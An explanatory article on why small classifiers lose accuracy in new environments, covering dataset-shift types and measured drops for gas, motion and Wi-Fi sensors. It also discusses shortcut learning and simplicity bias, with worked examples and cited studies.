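# Out-of-distribution generalisation of small classifiers: why accuracy falls in a new environment and what helps

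## What does it mean to train a classifier in one environment and test it in another?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on data from conditions that its training data did not include. It matters when people build a model in one setting and use it in another. For example, engineers might tune a gas detector in a laboratory and install it in a factory, or develop a fall detector on young volunteers for older people to wear. Models usually lose accuracy in the new setting. Researchers have studied this loss under several names, including dataset shift, concept drift and domain generalisation. Small classifiers are particularly vulnerable because they often run on cheap devices far from where engineers trained them.

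A supervised classifier is a function that takes a list of measurements (the features) and returns one of a fixed set of classes (the label). Engineers collect examples with known labels, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its outputs match those labels as well as possible. The engineers then count how often the function is right on the test set, a second batch of labelled examples that the algorithm never used. A good test score predicts a good score in use only if the training examples, the test examples and the future inputs all come from the same probability distribution. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) points out that textbook methods assume this. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reports that real applications often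 violate the assumption.

### How small is small

The smallest models here are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the sum into a probability. With one feature and two classes, a logistic regression has two parameters. The largest models are neural networks with about 60,000 parameters. The gas classifier in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020) is between these in size, with 7,575 parameters. It takes 128 features from 16 metal-oxide sensors and passes them through layers of 50 and 20 units to five outputs, one per gas.

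The upper end comes from sound recognition. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that hears one second of audio and identifies which of ten places, such as a park, a tram or an airport, it was recorded in. The network has 61,148 parameters of two bytes each, which take up 122.3 kB, just under the contest's limit of 128 kB. Because the limit applies to memory, lower precision allows more parameters. The official rules, *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information* (DCASE, 2025), allow 32,000 parameters at 32 bits or 128,000 at 8 bits. The organisers based these limits on the Cortex-M4, a common class of microcontroller.

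People accept such limits mainly because of the hardware. Manufacturers ship tens of billions of simple microcontrollers a year, at a few dollars apiece, for wearables, appliances, cars and industrial sensors, according to *From Compression to Deployment* (2026). *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys devices ranging from a processor inside the sensor package, with 8 kB of memory and a draw of about one milliwatt, to chips with around 500 kB that draw up to 500 milliwatts. A model on the device responds quickly, keeps the user's data private and works without a network connection. Developers usually train the model elsewhere and copy it to the device, which then only makes predictions. Pavan and colleagues report that such models frequently underperform outside curated data, and they found about 70 works that try to move some of the learning onto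 the device for that reason.

### Environments and error

An environment, or domain, is one condition under which data is collected, such as a single room, person, device or month. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities from body-worn sensors, tests generalisation across changes in person, sensor position, dataset and time.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Arjovsky (2019), uses the standard notation. Each environment $e$ has a joint distribution $P^e(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of features $x$ and label $y$. The error $R^e(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss in that environment. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R^e(h)$ is the probability of a mistake, and accuracy is $1 - R^e(h)$.

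Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the samples from all the training environments and picks the classifier with the lowest average error over the pool. With $m$ training environments that contribute equally many samples, ERM looks for the $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(h),$$

using the errors on the samples as estimates of the true ones. (In practice the algorithm minimises a smooth substitute for the error count; Warner and colleagues used cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the true class a low score.) The formula contains only the training environments. Whatever ERM achieves elsewhere depends on how the other environments resemble them.

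A problem is in-distribution when the test data come from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Arjovsky gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution problem, while translating requests from ordinary users is out-of-distribution because their phrasing is more colloquial and their sentence lengths differ. The drop is the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, in percentage points.

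A device might end up in many environments, so a single score for out-of-distribution performance requires choosing how to combine the results from each. Arjovsky mostly uses the worst case, $R^{OOD}(h) = \max_e R^e(h)$, where $e$ ranges over every environment that might occur. One hopelessly noisy environment can dominate this score and hide differences between two classifiers in all the others. Taking an average instead requires stating how likely each environment is, which people rarely know in a form they can compute with.

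### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution factors in two ways: $P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sorts distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the relation $P(y|x)$ between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the training set contained few images that looked like the night-time ones. Faulty equipment can have a similar effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that if the remote sensors in a network break down at different rates, the data over-represent the areas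 where the sensors kept working.

Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in the class frequencies $P(y)$ while the distribution of readings within each class stays the same. Class frequencies change in the gas recordings that Warner and colleagues used, where toluene is missing from three of the ten collection periods. Engineers sometimes cause label shift on purpose. They discard examples of a common class so that a rare one, such as a machine fault, makes up half the training set, but faults are still rare where the classifier is deployed. This shift is easy to correct because the engineers know the proportions they changed and can reweight the classifier's output probabilities to match.

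Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, $P(y|x)$. An ageing gas sensor responds differently to the same gas, so a reading that used to indicate ethanol may come to indicate acetone. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* ranks this as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(y|x)$ is what a classifier estimates.

This sorting is not clean, because it depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In card fraud, an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the customer's behaviour determines the label. In medical diagnosis the label, a disease, produces the symptoms. Most sensing problems are like diagnosis, because the gas causes the reading. For these problems, Moreno-Torres and colleagues count any change in $P(x|y)$ as concept shift if the class frequencies stay the same, even though an engineer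 watching the data stream would probably say that the inputs had changed. A more useful name for many sensor faults is domain shift, a term from Amos Storkey's chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. In domain shift, an underlying quantity $x_0$ keeps its relation to the label, but the device reports $x = f(x_0)$ and $f$ changes, for example when the lighting or the unit of measurement changes. This description is more hopeful because the fault can be corrected if $f$ can be undone.

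Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set these cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Such shifts now seem more common and easier to handle than they thought. In *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013) proposed methods for changes in the class frequencies and in the readings each class produces, and tested them on synthetic and real data. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other.

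### One sensor, two classes

An example with one sensor shows how a small change in $f$ can make a good classifier much less accurate. Suppose the classifier uses the sensor's reading to distinguish two equally common classes, A and B. In the first room, the readings for each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the mean is 0 for A and 2 for B. The best rule is to answer A when the reading is below 1, the midpoint between the means, and B when it is above 1. This threshold lies two standard deviations from each mean, so 2.3% of each class falls on the wrong side and accuracy is 97.7%.

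Now the owner carries the device to a second room, where something (the temperature, perhaps) adds a constant to every reading.

| Offset | A correct | B correct | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | none |
| +1 | 50.0% | over 99.9% | 75.0% | 22.7 points |
| +2 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 51.1% | 46.6 points |

With an offset of +1, the readings for A centre on the threshold, and the classifier gets half of them wrong. With an offset of +2, the readings for A centre where those for B used to be, so the classifier labels almost everything B and is right about half the time.

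The task is no harder in the room with the larger offset. The two means are still 2 apart and the spread is the same, so a threshold of 3 would score 97.7% there. Subtracting 2 from every reading and keeping the old threshold gives the same result. But a reading of 2, which indicated B with a probability above 99.9% in the first room, now indicates A with the same probability. More data from the first room would not help, because it would only estimate the threshold of 1 more precisely.

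Adding training data from a second environment changes the threshold that ERM learns. If the training set contains equal numbers of samples from a room with no offset and a room with an offset of +1, a single threshold of 1.5 gives the lowest pooled error. This threshold is not optimal for either room. Its accuracy is 92.0% in each of them and 57.9% in a room with an offset of +2.

### With and without data from the new room

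An offset between environments can be subtracted only if it is known. Domain generalisation methods try to do well in an unseen environment without any samples from it. Domain adaptation allows such samples, though in most research they are unlabelled. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines both terms. Lu and colleagues divide the field further by what a method may use and when.

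| Setting | Data from the new environment | When the model may adjust to it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Never |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled or labelled | During training |
| Source-free adaptation | Unlabelled, with the original training data no longer available | After training, before use |
| Test-time adaptation | The inputs that arrive in use | During use |

Most work on domain generalisation assumes several training environments, because a method can be used to find patterns that hold across all of them. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of the field, contrasts this with the single-source case, where all the training data come from one environment and there are no others to compare it with.

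Adaptation is easy in the example if a technician has a few labelled samples from the new room. Without labels, the technician can still correct for the offset if A and B stay equally common. The average reading was 1 in the first room and is 3 in the room with the +2 offset, so subtracting the difference from every reading restores accuracy to 97.7%. The same method does harm if the class proportions change. If the new room has no offset but B makes up 80% of the samples, the average rises to 1.6, and subtracting 0.6 from every reading lowers accuracy from 97.7% to about 83%. The technician could avoid this mistake by looking at the full distribution of readings, since the two clusters would still be at 0 and 2. That would not help in a room where one class never occurs. A single cluster at 2 could be B with no offset or A with an offset of +2, and the technician cannot tell which from any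 number of unlabelled readings.

Labels from the new environment would make the problem easy, but they are expensive to collect. Warner and colleagues explain that recalibrating a gas sensor takes a skilled operator and precisely controlled conditions. Pavan and colleagues note that, for devices already in the field, nobody can validate an adapted model before it starts operating. These difficulties are the practical case for domain generalisation, which does without labels from the new environment.

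The DCASE sound-recognition contest limits what information about the test environment entrants may use. Each test recording comes with the identity of its recording device if that device appeared in the training data, and otherwise with the tag "unknown". Entrants may fine-tune a separate model for each known device. Doing so raised the average accuracy of the network that Schmid and colleagues supplied from 50.7% to 51.9%. Accuracy on recordings from unknown devices did not improve, because those recordings go to the general model. For the final evaluation recordings, DCASE also forbids using statistics about the set to make decisions, and requires a separate decision on each recording. Subtracting the new room's average reading would break both rules.

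## How far does accuracy fall on real sensors?

Measured drops range from nothing to more than 60 percentage points. On the best-known gas dataset, classifiers lose 10 to 15 points on average when the test data come from a different period than the training data. A classifier of arm movements loses about as much when its wearer moves from the laboratory to a kitchen, if it is scored on whole movements. The largest drops occur in Wi-Fi sensing, where accuracy in a new room can fall almost to chance. In one unseen room, though, a Wi-Fi classifier did as well as in familiar ones.

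### Gas sensors over months and years

A metal-oxide gas sensor is a small heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. The reaction also permanently alters the film a little, so the sensor's response to a given gas drifts with each measurement.

The standard dataset for studying this drift is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012). Between January 2007 and February 2011, researchers at the University of California San Diego collected 36 months of recordings from an array of 16 sensors. They exposed the array to ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, at concentrations from 5 to 1,000 parts per million. A computer controlled the gas delivery to keep human error low. The dataset contains 13,910 measurements in ten consecutive batches, each covering one to five months.

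Identifying the gas is very easy within a single batch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives cross-validation results for nine of the ten batches. For each one, a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary in the widest gap between classes) trains on nine tenths of the batch and labels the remaining tenth, repeating this until it has labelled every tenth. Accuracy ranges from 98.9% to 100%, with a mean of 99.7%.

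Warner and colleagues trained their network on a single batch and tested it on all ten, repeating this 30 times for each training batch. Accuracy was lower when the training and test batches were further apart in time. They then ran a test closer to real use, training the network on every batch up to some point and testing it on the next one.

| Test batch | Months it covers | Accuracy after training on all earlier batches |
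|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 to 13 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14 and 15 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 97.4% |
| 6 | 17 to 20 | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22 and 23 | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 89.6% |
| 10 | 36 | 73.7% |

The mean accuracy is 86.9%, an average drop of about 13 points. This figure is rough because Warner and colleagues left out toluene and used a different classifier from the one that reached 99.7%.

The lowest score is on batch 10, which dates from six months after the last training data, but the time gap does not fully explain the differences in accuracy. Batches 5 and 7 each directly follow the previous batch, yet accuracy is 97.4% on batch 5 and 79.2% on batch 7. The San Diego researchers exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches and varied the gas concentrations, which may be why accuracy could fall nearly as much after one month as after six. An owner of such a device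 would find it hard to predict when it needs recalibrating.

Another experiment on the same data, in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran, 2026), gives a similar drop. The team held out each batch in turn and trained on the other nine. They also withheld one gas at a time, to test whether their system could flag an unfamiliar smell. Accuracy on the remaining gases was between 85% and 89%. The paper describes this as a fall from near-perfect accuracy, but the near-perfect figure (98.6% to 99.6%) comes from a separate experiment that used another sensor array to identify root diseases on acorns. The within-batch accuracy of 99.7% is a fairer baseline and gives a drop of 11 to 15 points. These classifiers scored about the same as the network of Warner and colleagues, even though they usually had training data from after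 the test period as well as before it, and a device in use never has later data.

Scores on newer arrays can be much lower. In *LDAC-Net*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used recordings of three substances, taken with a 62-channel array on 40 days across a year. They trained on the earliest days and tested on the latest. Ordinary networks scored between 43.4% and 59.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Their own network, which learns to correct for drift within each recording, reached 70.6%, but it has about 720,000 parameters, too many for most microcontrollers.

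The same team also tested on SmellNet, a dataset of 50 nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables recorded on six days with a portable six-channel sensor array. When trained on five days and tested on the sixth, ordinary networks scored 21% to 37%, and the team's network scored 68.2%. Slow baseline drift seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Replacing each reading with its difference from the reading 25 seconds earlier raised the accuracy of a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence, from 27.7% to 53.8%.

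Removing the baseline also removes information, because the absolute level of a reading depends partly on the substance. The team's network scored 68.2%, while a version that discarded this level scored 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on familiar days for either test, so the size of the drop on new days is unknown. Accuracy may be low even on familiar days, because the network has to tell 50 smells apart with six channels.

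*Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) compares how well classifiers detect disease from breath in familiar and unfamiliar weeks. The researchers collected one breath sample from each of 1,234 people over 13 weeks and measured it with a 17-channel electronic nose. Each person was either healthy or had one of eight diseases. By day 53 the signals fluctuated more than on day 2 and their levels had shifted. The researchers scored ten methods by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it (0.5 is guessing). Every method's AUC was 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the test samples came from weeks outside the training data than when they came from a random split.

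Even a loss of that size matters, because these classifiers were weak to begin with. The best AUC on unseen weeks was 0.74 to 0.76, for some lung conditions, and for other diseases the methods did hardly better than guessing. Part of the loss probably arises because the random split inflates the original score. The clinics recruited different groups of patients in different weeks, and all the tuberculosis patients came in the last two, so a classifier tested on a random split can score well by recognising the week.

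### Arm movements in a laboratory and a kitchen

With body-worn motion sensors, the main change between environments is how people move. Akbari, Horemans and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a system for monitoring stroke patients at home could be trained on exercises done in a clinic, in *Evaluating generalization of arm movement identification using machine learning*. Their participants were twelve healthy volunteers with a mean age of 29.

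In the laboratory, each volunteer sat at a table and made three movements on instruction, 50 times each: reaching forward, lifting a hand to the mouth, and rotating the forearm. The same people then fetched bread, opened a tap, washed their faces, drank from a cup and spread butter in a mock kitchen, moving however they liked. Reaching up to a cabinet and putting a cup down on a table both counted as reaching, so movements within a class varied far more in the kitchen than in the laboratory.

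Four sensors, on the hand, forearm, upper arm and shoulder, measured acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. A fifth, on the wrist, stood in for a smartwatch. The researchers split the recorded movements into half-second windows and trained two classifiers on the laboratory data alone. The first was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, trained on 20 summary features of the signals. The second was a deep network that took the signals themselves as input. Its layer sizes imply roughly 60,000 parameters.

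| Test | Random forest | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, half-second windows | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Kitchen, half-second windows | 69.1% | 58.0% |
| Kitchen, whole movements | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Kitchen, whole movements, trained on other people | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| Kitchen, whole movements, wrist sensor only | 76.0% | 61.7% |

These are balanced accuracies, which average the results for the three movements, and guessing would give 33%. For single windows, accuracy drops by 30 points for the forest and 38.5 for the deep network. For whole movements, it drops by 12 to 13 points, since accuracy in the laboratory was close to 100%. The researchers gave each whole movement the most common label among its windows. This gives the right answer whenever the correct label is more common than either of the others, even if many windows are labelled wrongly.

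However, voting requires knowing when each movement starts and ends, and the researchers marked these times by hand from video. They also left walking and sitting down out of the scoring, so the classifiers never had to detect whether a relevant movement was taking place. A device in a real home would have to do both tasks itself, and its accuracy would probably be lower than the whole-movement figures.

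The sample is also small. Each person's kitchen test had 14 movements, three of them lifts, so one mislabelled lift lowers that person's score by 11 points. The deep network's scores for individual people ranged from 72% to 100%, so its 1.4-point lead over the forest on whole movements is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

The choice of sensors made a larger difference. With the wrist sensor alone, the forest lost 10.6 points and the deep network lost 26.2, so the simpler model was well ahead. Some of this loss would occur outside the kitchen too, because a wrist sensor captures less of the upper arm's movement wherever it is used.

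Training on other people's laboratory data also lowered accuracy. Adding the test person's own laboratory data to the pool did not help. The scores were 77.3% and 82.6%. So the loss does not seem to come from leaving the test person out of the training data. It may come from pooling people who move differently, or from using only one of each person's five laboratory sessions in the pooled training set.

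Akbari and colleagues conclude that their methods generalise well. This conclusion is reasonable for whole movements with four sensors, but overstated for the deep network with one wrist sensor.

### Wi-Fi sensing in an unseen room

Wi-Fi sensing works out what a person is doing, without wearables or cameras, from how their body disturbs radio signals between a transmitter and a receiver. For each of many narrow frequency bands, the receiver estimates how much the signal has weakened (its amplitude) and how far its wave has shifted (its phase). These estimates are called channel state information.

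The signal reaches the receiver directly and through many reflections off walls, furniture and people, and the receiver measures only the sum of these waves. Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026) explain in *XAI2CSI* that this gives every setting its own "fingerprint", and that even minor changes to the surroundings alter it. In *DGSense*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a similar dependence on the room, position and person for millimetre-wave radar and sensing with sound.

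A small calculation shows why the room matters so much. Suppose that the direct path and the fixed reflections add up to a wave of amplitude 1, and the reflection from the body has amplitude 0.2. The receiver then measures

$$A = |1 + 0.2\,e^{i\varphi}|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the two waves. If they are in step, $A$ is 1.20. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, $A$ is about 1.02. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a gesture that lengthens the body's path by 1.5 cm changes $\varphi$ by a quarter of a cycle. In one room, the gesture might take the waves out of step, and the amplitude falls from 1.20 to 1.02. In another, where the fixed reflections arrive with a different delay, the same gesture brings the waves into step, and the amplitude rises from 1.02 to 1.20. Subtracting the amplitude of the empty room, which is 1 in both cases, leaves the two readings just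 as different. This is a harder kind of shift than a constant offset.

Guarino and colleagues tested a classifier on recordings of three people in a laboratory, an office and a hall. The five classes were an empty room, sitting, walking, running and jumping. The classifier was a network with three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole input), light enough to run in real time on edge devices. When the training data included all three settings, accuracy was 88% to 98%. When it excluded the office, accuracy there was at most 28%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

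Accuracy fell less with a new person in a familiar room, though for one of the three people it was still no higher than 65%. In that test, networks that used only amplitude or only phase often labelled the empty room as a person doing something, which would be a serious fault in an alarm. Using both almost eliminated this error.

The design of the test partly explains the size of the office drop. The in-distribution test used a fifth of the same 80-second recordings that supplied the training data, so the person, the furniture and the day were the same. The training data for the office test came from one person in two rooms, so it had very little variety. Many Wi-Fi studies do not test in a new environment at all. Of the 14 earlier studies that Guarino and colleagues compare, six tested their models only in the context where they had trained them.

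In another severe case, the drop depended heavily on which room was new. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on new samples from three familiar rooms and 40.8% in a fourth. The 40.8% would presumably have been lower if the researchers had not used a handful of labelled examples from the fourth room to fit the last stage of the classifier. Yet when they held out one of the original three rooms instead, accuracy was 89.6%, as good as in familiar rooms, so a test on that room alone would have missed the problem.

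New equipment can reduce accuracy as much as a new room. In *maxVSTAR* (Liu, 2025), a small recurrent network recognised activities with 93.5% accuracy, but its accuracy was 49.1% on uncalibrated hardware. A camera with its own recognition software then labelled the new signals, and one round of retraining on these labels raised accuracy to 81.5%. The network could evidently still do the task once it had labelled data from the new device.

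One possible remedy is to remove much of the room from the signal before classification. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) presents BeamLens, which uses the reports that Wi-Fi devices send back to their router about the state of the channel. BeamLens turns these into a map of the directions and delays of the incoming paths. On such a map, a wall and a person mostly appear in different places, so subtracting a map of the empty room leaves mainly the person. (The amplitude in the calculation above had already merged the two, which is why subtraction did not help there.)

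The subtraction is only approximate, because the method discards any path that the body weakens. The method also needs several seconds of recording in the empty room before each session, which counts as a small amount of unlabelled data from the new environment. An installer could easily collect this in an empty living room.

### Mild and severe drops

All the drops above 40 points in the table are from Wi-Fi sensing, and so is the one comparison with no drop. The largest drops call for some caution because *Beyond Alignment* and *maxVSTAR* both introduce a remedy, and a remedy looks better after a large fall, which gave the researchers a reason to present a hard case. Accuracy can collapse in a new environment, particularly in radio sensing, but most of the comparisons in the table show a smaller drop.

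The rows are not strictly comparable because they differ in the number of classes and in how strict the in-distribution test was. The two gas tests by Zhang and colleagues have no in-distribution figure, so their drop can't be calculated.

| Study | Change of environment | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop in points | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Gas, next batch, mean of eight | about 99.7% | 86.9% | about 13 | Mild |
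| Warner and colleagues | Gas, next batch, worst case | about 99.7% | 73.7% | about 26 | Moderate |
| Siwek and colleagues | Gas, any held-out batch | about 99.7% | 85% to 89% | 11 to 15 | Mild |
| Poddiakov and colleagues | Breath, unseen weeks | AUC, random split | AUC, at best 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.05 to 0.12 of AUC | Mild |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three substances, later in the year | not given | 43.4% to 70.6% | unknown | Unknown |
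| Zhang and colleagues | 50 substances, unseen day | not given | 21.1% to 68.2% | unknown | Unknown |
| Akbari and colleagues | Laboratory to kitchen, whole movements | near 100% | 86.5% to 88.0% | 12 to 13 | Mild |
| Akbari and colleagues | Laboratory to kitchen, windows, random forest | 99.2% | 69.1% | 30 | Moderate |
| Akbari and colleagues | Laboratory to kitchen, windows, deep network | 96.5% | 58.0% | 38.5 | Moderate |
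| *Beyond Alignment* | Wi-Fi, one of the three original rooms held out | 88.6% | 89.6% | none | None |
| Guarino and colleagues | Wi-Fi, unseen person | 88% to 98% | at most 65% | 23 or more | Moderate |
| Liu | Wi-Fi, uncalibrated hardware | 93.5% | 49.1% | 44 | Severe |
| *Beyond Alignment* | Wi-Fi, fourth room, a few labels allowed | above 89% | 40.8% | 48 | Severe |
| Guarino and colleagues | Wi-Fi, unseen office | 88% to 98% | at most 28% | 60 or more | Severe |

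## Why does a classifier that fits its training environment fail in another?

There are four main reasons why a classifier loses accuracy in a new environment:

- The new inputs may lie in a region where training never tested the decision boundary, the line that separates the inputs of one class from those of another.
- The classifier may rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training environments but not elsewhere.
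- Training may have picked, by chance, one of many classifiers that fit the training data equally well but disagree on other data.
- The relation between input and label may have changed, so that no fixed classifier can do well in both places.

Several of these can contribute to the same failure.

### Inputs outside the training range

Training fits the boundary only where there are examples. Suppose a gas alarm should sound whenever a sensor's reading exceeds $x^2$, where $x$ is the temperature on some scale. In the training room, $x$ stays between 0 and 1. A linear classifier cannot represent the curve, but the line $x - 1/6$ stays within 1/6 of it over this range, so the classifier makes mistakes only on readings close to the boundary. In a hotter room, where $x$ is 3, the correct threshold is 9 but the line gives 2.8, so every reading between 2.8 and 9 sets off a false alarm.

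The relation between reading, temperature and label is the same in both rooms, so this is covariate shift. A more flexible model would not necessarily do better, because it could follow the curve closely between 0 and 1 and take any shape outside that range. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a classifier to work outside the regions its training environments cover. But prior knowledge can be enough. An engineer who knew that the threshold was proportional to the square of the temperature could estimate the constant of proportionality in the first room and use it in the second.

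The arm-movement classifiers probably had this problem when their wearers moved from the laboratory to the kitchen.

A feature unrelated to the label can also reduce accuracy when it goes outside its training range. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) drew a line in one colour channel of every training image, whatever its class. When they made the line brighter in the test images, as a camera fault might, the accuracy of a large image-recognition network fell by at least 27%. The brightness had not varied in training, so training could not make the network insensitive to it.

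### A shortcut that stops working

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can score well by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a similar shortcut in a skin-cancer classifier, which relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A classifier meant to help with the diagnosis would be used before anyone had marked the lesion.

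To study the problem in a controlled setting, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test environment.

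According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the network was small and fully connected, with two hidden layers and inputs of 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels.

| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that follows the colour | 85% (average of 90% and 80%) | 10% |
| Rule that follows the shape | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
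| Same training, images in greyscale | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule can beat 85% on new samples from the training environments, even if it uses both features. When colour and shape disagree there, colour is right 65% of the time, so the best rule always follows the colour, and ERM searches for this rule. The network came close to it, and its accuracy in the test environment was far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must have followed the shape some of the time, because following the colour alone would have scored 10%. Its training score of 87.4% suggests it also memorised some of the flipped labels.

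The greyscale result shows that the network was able to learn the shapes. It used colour because colour was better evidence in the data it had. One clue to the problem was available, since colour was less reliable in one training environment than in the other, but ERM pools the environments and so discards it. (Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues were proposing, tries to use this clue.)

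The reversal makes the experiment more severe than most real cases. On a real device, a shortcut is more likely to become uninformative than to reverse, and a rule that follows an uninformative colour would score 50%. The experiment also puts shape at a disadvantage, because the flipped labels limit its accuracy to 75%. In many real tasks the proper feature is almost perfectly reliable, so one might expect a classifier to learn it.

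### Why training favours simple features

Networks often use the simpler feature even when it is no more reliable than the others, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single gap separates the positive examples from the negative ones. In a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

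One experiment used a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which was enough for 100% accuracy. To see which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test samples, which breaks its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the linear feature, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 others. This held even for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which has only about 5,000 weights. Networks reached 100% accuracy with the five-slab features once the linear feature was removed, so those features were not too hard to learn.

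Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy in the training environment. In another test, Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature, with noise added so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, with seven-slab features that could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new samples.

A single step of training suggests why. Suppose the two labels are +1 and −1, and the data has a linear feature that always equals the label and a three-slab feature that is 0 for one class and, for the other, −1 or +1 equally often. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a simple linear unit, the first change is proportional to the average of label times feature. For the linear feature this product is 1 in every example, so all the examples push the weight the same way.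 For the three-slab feature, the examples at −1 and +1 cancel out and those at 0 contribute nothing. A network can use this feature only after some of its hidden units have learned to respond to −1 and +1 separately, and by then the linear feature may already fit the data. Yunis (2026) points out in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that examples a network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so they do little to make it learn anything more.

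Yunis tested this idea on images that Shah and colleagues had made by stacking the digit 0 with a car or the digit 1 with a truck. Large networks had ignored the vehicles, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. Yunis trained a network, found the directions in its weights that mattered most, and trained a new network while blocking those directions. After several rounds, the networks extracted much more information from the vehicles. The method did not work on larger image-recognition networks, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a remedy.

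Gradient descent is probably only part of the reason networks learn simple solutions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which training methods that use no gradients also favoured them. In one example from Shah and colleagues, the simple solution took up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one, so even a random search would usually find it first. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that networks tend towards simple functions even before training. It also cites work in which a stronger bias towards simplicity improved accuracy on images. The bias is often helpful, and it does harm only when the shortcut is simpler than the feature that generalises.

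Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used datasets whose features were obvious by design because they lacked a general definition of a feature. It is less clear how extreme simplicity bias is on real sensor readings.

The amount of training data also affects which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $c(p)$ bits per label to correct its mistakes. With $N$ training samples, the total is

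$$L(p) + N\,c(p).$$

A simple rule gives the shorter total description when the number of samples $N$ is small, and a more accurate rule does when $N$ is large. For example, if a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.1 bits per label, its total is shorter above 10,000 samples.

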